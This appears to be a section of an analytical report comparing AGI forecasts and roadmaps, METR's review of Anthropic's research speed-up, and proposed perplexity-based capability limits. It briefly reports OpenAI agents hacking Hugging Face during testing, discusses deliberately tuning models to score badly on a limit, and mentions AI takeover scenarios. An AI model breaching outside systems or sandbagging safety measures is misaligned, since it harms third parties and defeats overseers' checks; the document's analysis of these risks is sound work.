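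The group's dates have also moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen both had 2031. Kapoor et al. record that by November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Lifland to 2035 and Larsen to 2033. A year later, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

These forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds in public. But a government that rewrote its plans after each revision would have slowed its preparations in late 2025 and rushed them in late 2026. The shift towards earlier dates over the past five years is much clearer than the movement in any one year.

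### How fast takeoff would be

People who argue about a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often mean different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls the takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output doubles in four years if it grows 19% a year, so even this slow takeoff would transform the world very quickly.

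The takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate on Bostrom's scale, since AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project argues that this doesn't require a sudden jump, because continuous progress can also be very fast. The practical dispute is over how much time people would have to notice the change and respond.

Some researchers think the steep part will never come, because a lack of chips, data or new ideas could put a decade or more between AI that automates research and superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will build strong AGI inside a laboratory, since it would have to learn from the real world, which is slow. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of such learning because companies couldn't put unsafe cars on the roads to gather data.

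The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars learned slowly because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and that AI research could fix this. The comparison shows that rapid learning is possible, but not how close developers are to achieving it. It is also less relevant to delays that don't depend on how fast anyone learns, such as the wait for a five-year drug trial to finish.

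METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most relevant measurement so far. Sarma and colleagues had warned that a rising share of automated research wouldn't prove that a takeoff was near, because companies might need the automation just to keep up their usual pace. METR avoided this problem by measuring how fast the models improved, and estimated that their rate of improvement had doubled.

A single doubling of the pace is consistent with very different timelines, though. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at the old pace. If the doubled pace lasts, it will take two and a half years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, it will take about 17 months, and if it soon falls back to the old rate, nearly five years. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that no observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

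### How fast AI spreads through the economy

The evidence so far favours forecasts of slow change in the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. Research on Danish workers found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024.

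These figures predate capable AI agents, and a slow start doesn't rule out large effects later. Companies often have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive, and economists call the resulting delay the productivity J-curve.

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. While hospitals hesitated over official AI tools, 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But these studies count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't measure how much of the work depends on it.

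The project's better reply is that its story needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI rapidly. The companies are expert users and face few rules that would slow them down. Employment figures are therefore a fair test of a roadmap's economic forecasts but a poor test of its most dangerous part, because AI could transform research inside a few companies while most offices changed slowly.

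Slow adoption could still affect who gains power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained from past technological revolutions were those that spread a technology widely, which were not always those that invented it. His argument is a reason to doubt roadmaps in which the leading laboratory determines who gains power, unless its AI can do the work of spreading itself.

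### The outcome for humanity

Sarma and colleagues list no signal for the outcome, and it is hard to think of one that deserves even a medium grade. Evidence has so far barely narrowed the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%. *AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a slowdown, which start from roughly the same premises. A roadmap that branches this way can show the choice people face, but it doesn't predict what they will choose.

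It also warns of an outcome in which the technology works as intended. If a company aligned a superintelligence, a handful of people, or just one, might control it and be able to take over the world. This would be terrible for almost everyone, but it isn't loss of dominance as defined here, because humans would still decide what happens. A forecaster who gives one number for "AI takeover" should say whether it includes this case.

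### Forecasts, targets and recommendations

Documents called "roadmaps" have quite different purposes. *AI 2027* is a forecast. It states that it aims for accuracy and doesn't recommend anything, so it fails if the events it predicts don't happen.

A year later some of the same people wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they call Plan A and describe as mainly a recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments deter cheating through what *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project explains that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

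Plan A recommends only the deal itself. The rest is a prediction of what would follow, including that just 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Nobody can score these predictions unless governments adopt something like the plan, though it may be good advice even if they never do.

The plan's schedule is already out of date, though its policies may still hold. The authors chose 2029 for the agreement because the story needed a definite date. Four months after publishing it, several of them forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, too early for a 2029 agreement to prevent. They now want an industry-wide pause to come before the agreement.

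OpenAI's roadmap is a set of targets. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company usually has more influence over whether it meets its targets than a forecaster has over whether a prediction comes true. OpenAI also decides what counts as an intern, so meeting that goal is weaker evidence than a result on a test that someone else designed.

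OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.85 in those seven months. If they kept rising at that rate, the agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028.

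That would be remarkable, but an automated researcher would also have to run projects that last months and decide which ones are worth starting. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may learn to pick those that suit the AI. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The numbers support the direction of OpenAI's roadmap much better than its deadline.

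| Roadmap | Forecast | Target | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The whole scenario, with 2027 as the most likely year | None | None |
| Plan A | What would follow from the deal | None | A deal between the United States and China, public research, superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
| OpenAI's research milestones | None beyond the belief that the target is achievable | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None |

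### What the two camps agreed in 2025

In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Their joint statement that November, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

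A year is long enough to have tested some of their shared expectations.

| What both camps expected | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course, to judge by the 94% score on FrontierMath |
| Before strong AGI, automation will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | In doubt, since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI |
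| In early 2029 AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Wrong already, if mathematics counts as science |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but the *AI 2027* side no longer seems to believe it |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Open |
| Developers have not solved alignment | Supports the statement: OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during testing |

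In every expectation that now looks wrong, both camps underestimated how fast AI would advance. Their agreement added little reason to trust these predictions, because the camps differed mainly about the 2030s and both assumed that the next few years would be fairly ordinary.

The two sides still disagree about what will happen once AI can do most AI research. *AI 2027* predicts rapid progress to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to slow that progress, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that their view of AI will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They have also said that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. METR's measurements are therefore a test of their view that they accepted in advance, and the results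 have not counted against it so far.

The two camps' policy advice has held up better than their forecasts because it doesn't depend on the pace of AI progress, which they misjudged. Both want independent auditors to examine AI systems during and after training, governments to hire technical experts, and companies to protect whistleblowers. They oppose giving today's AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only one camp expects an explosion.

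### How a roadmap changes what it predicts

A technology forecast can affect its own outcome by changing what engineers and investors do. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry later built its planning around this trend, and Moore described the result as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Suppliers, chipmakers and investors could all prepare for the same next step, and any company that fell behind expected to lose customers.

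Forecasts of AGI can work in the same way. A prediction that AGI is near attracts money and talented people, which brings AGI nearer. The direct effect of the money may be modest. If training computation is growing fourfold a year and a forecast persuades investors to double a company's budget once, the company reaches any given level of computation only six months earlier. A forecast that starts a race, in which every company keeps raising its budget to match the others, could have a much larger effect.

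Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much, and they publish the prediction partly to persuade people to slow it. If they succeed, no such AI will arrive in 2027, and critics will probably mock the forecast. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is a small example of the restraint they want. Forecasters could avoid some of the confusion by publishing two dates, one assuming that development continues as before and one assuming that people take their advice.

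Chipmakers could coordinate around Moore's law because everyone could count the components on a chip, but AGI has no agreed measure. A shared AGI roadmap therefore gives companies a vague goal to race towards, with no clear point at which to stop.

### Limits set by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a line on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

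They suggest perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so OpenAI's loss figures also give its trend. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

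The change of pace shows why a limit on capability could be more useful than a date. Suppose companies had agreed to stop and review their safeguards when perplexity had fallen by another 10%. They would have reached that point in just under five years on the old trend and in about eight months on the new one. A review date set using the old trend would have been about four years too late.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, including what it gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could keep making their models more powerful within the limit.

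Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Companies usually want good scores, but this limit would give them a reason to want bad ones. A developer might train a model to predict the test text poorly while leaving its other skills intact. Companies have bent the rules with much less at stake. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the model it had released.

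The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which outsiders can't inspect. A shared limit would need a sample that no company had trained on, held by someone all the companies trusted. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but it could still be used alongside tests of what AI agents can do.

### What outsiders can't check

The parts of a roadmap that matter most for safety are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can track investment or run public models on a benchmark, but the best evidence about takeoff is inside the AI companies, which have stronger models than the public can use. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

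Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, including forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR had to let Anthropic remove non-public information before publication, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list what was missing, but some of it was hard to describe without revealing it.

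Readers therefore have a respected evaluator's verdict but only part of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since evidence about why its research has sped up may also show competitors how to speed up theirs. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same explanation, and an outsider can't tell which is the case here.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research and the uncertainty around that estimate, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up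 of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because a doubling of the pace is also Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

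An earlier case shows that a company can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found the staff survey weak and said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion without other evidence. That other evidence, which included METR's own tests of the model, led it to accept that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. A reader with only the published report therefore had no good way to know that its conclusion was sound.

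Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to record in a standard form how much of their research is done by AI, and to share the records with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. No company has much reason to share first, because it might reveal secrets or invite regulation while its competitors disclosed nothing. Mowshowitz wants Congress to force disclosure by subpoenaing Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

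Wider access to the redacted evidence might not settle the disagreement. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. But if more experts could examine the same data, outsiders would at least learn whether those experts interpreted it as METR did.
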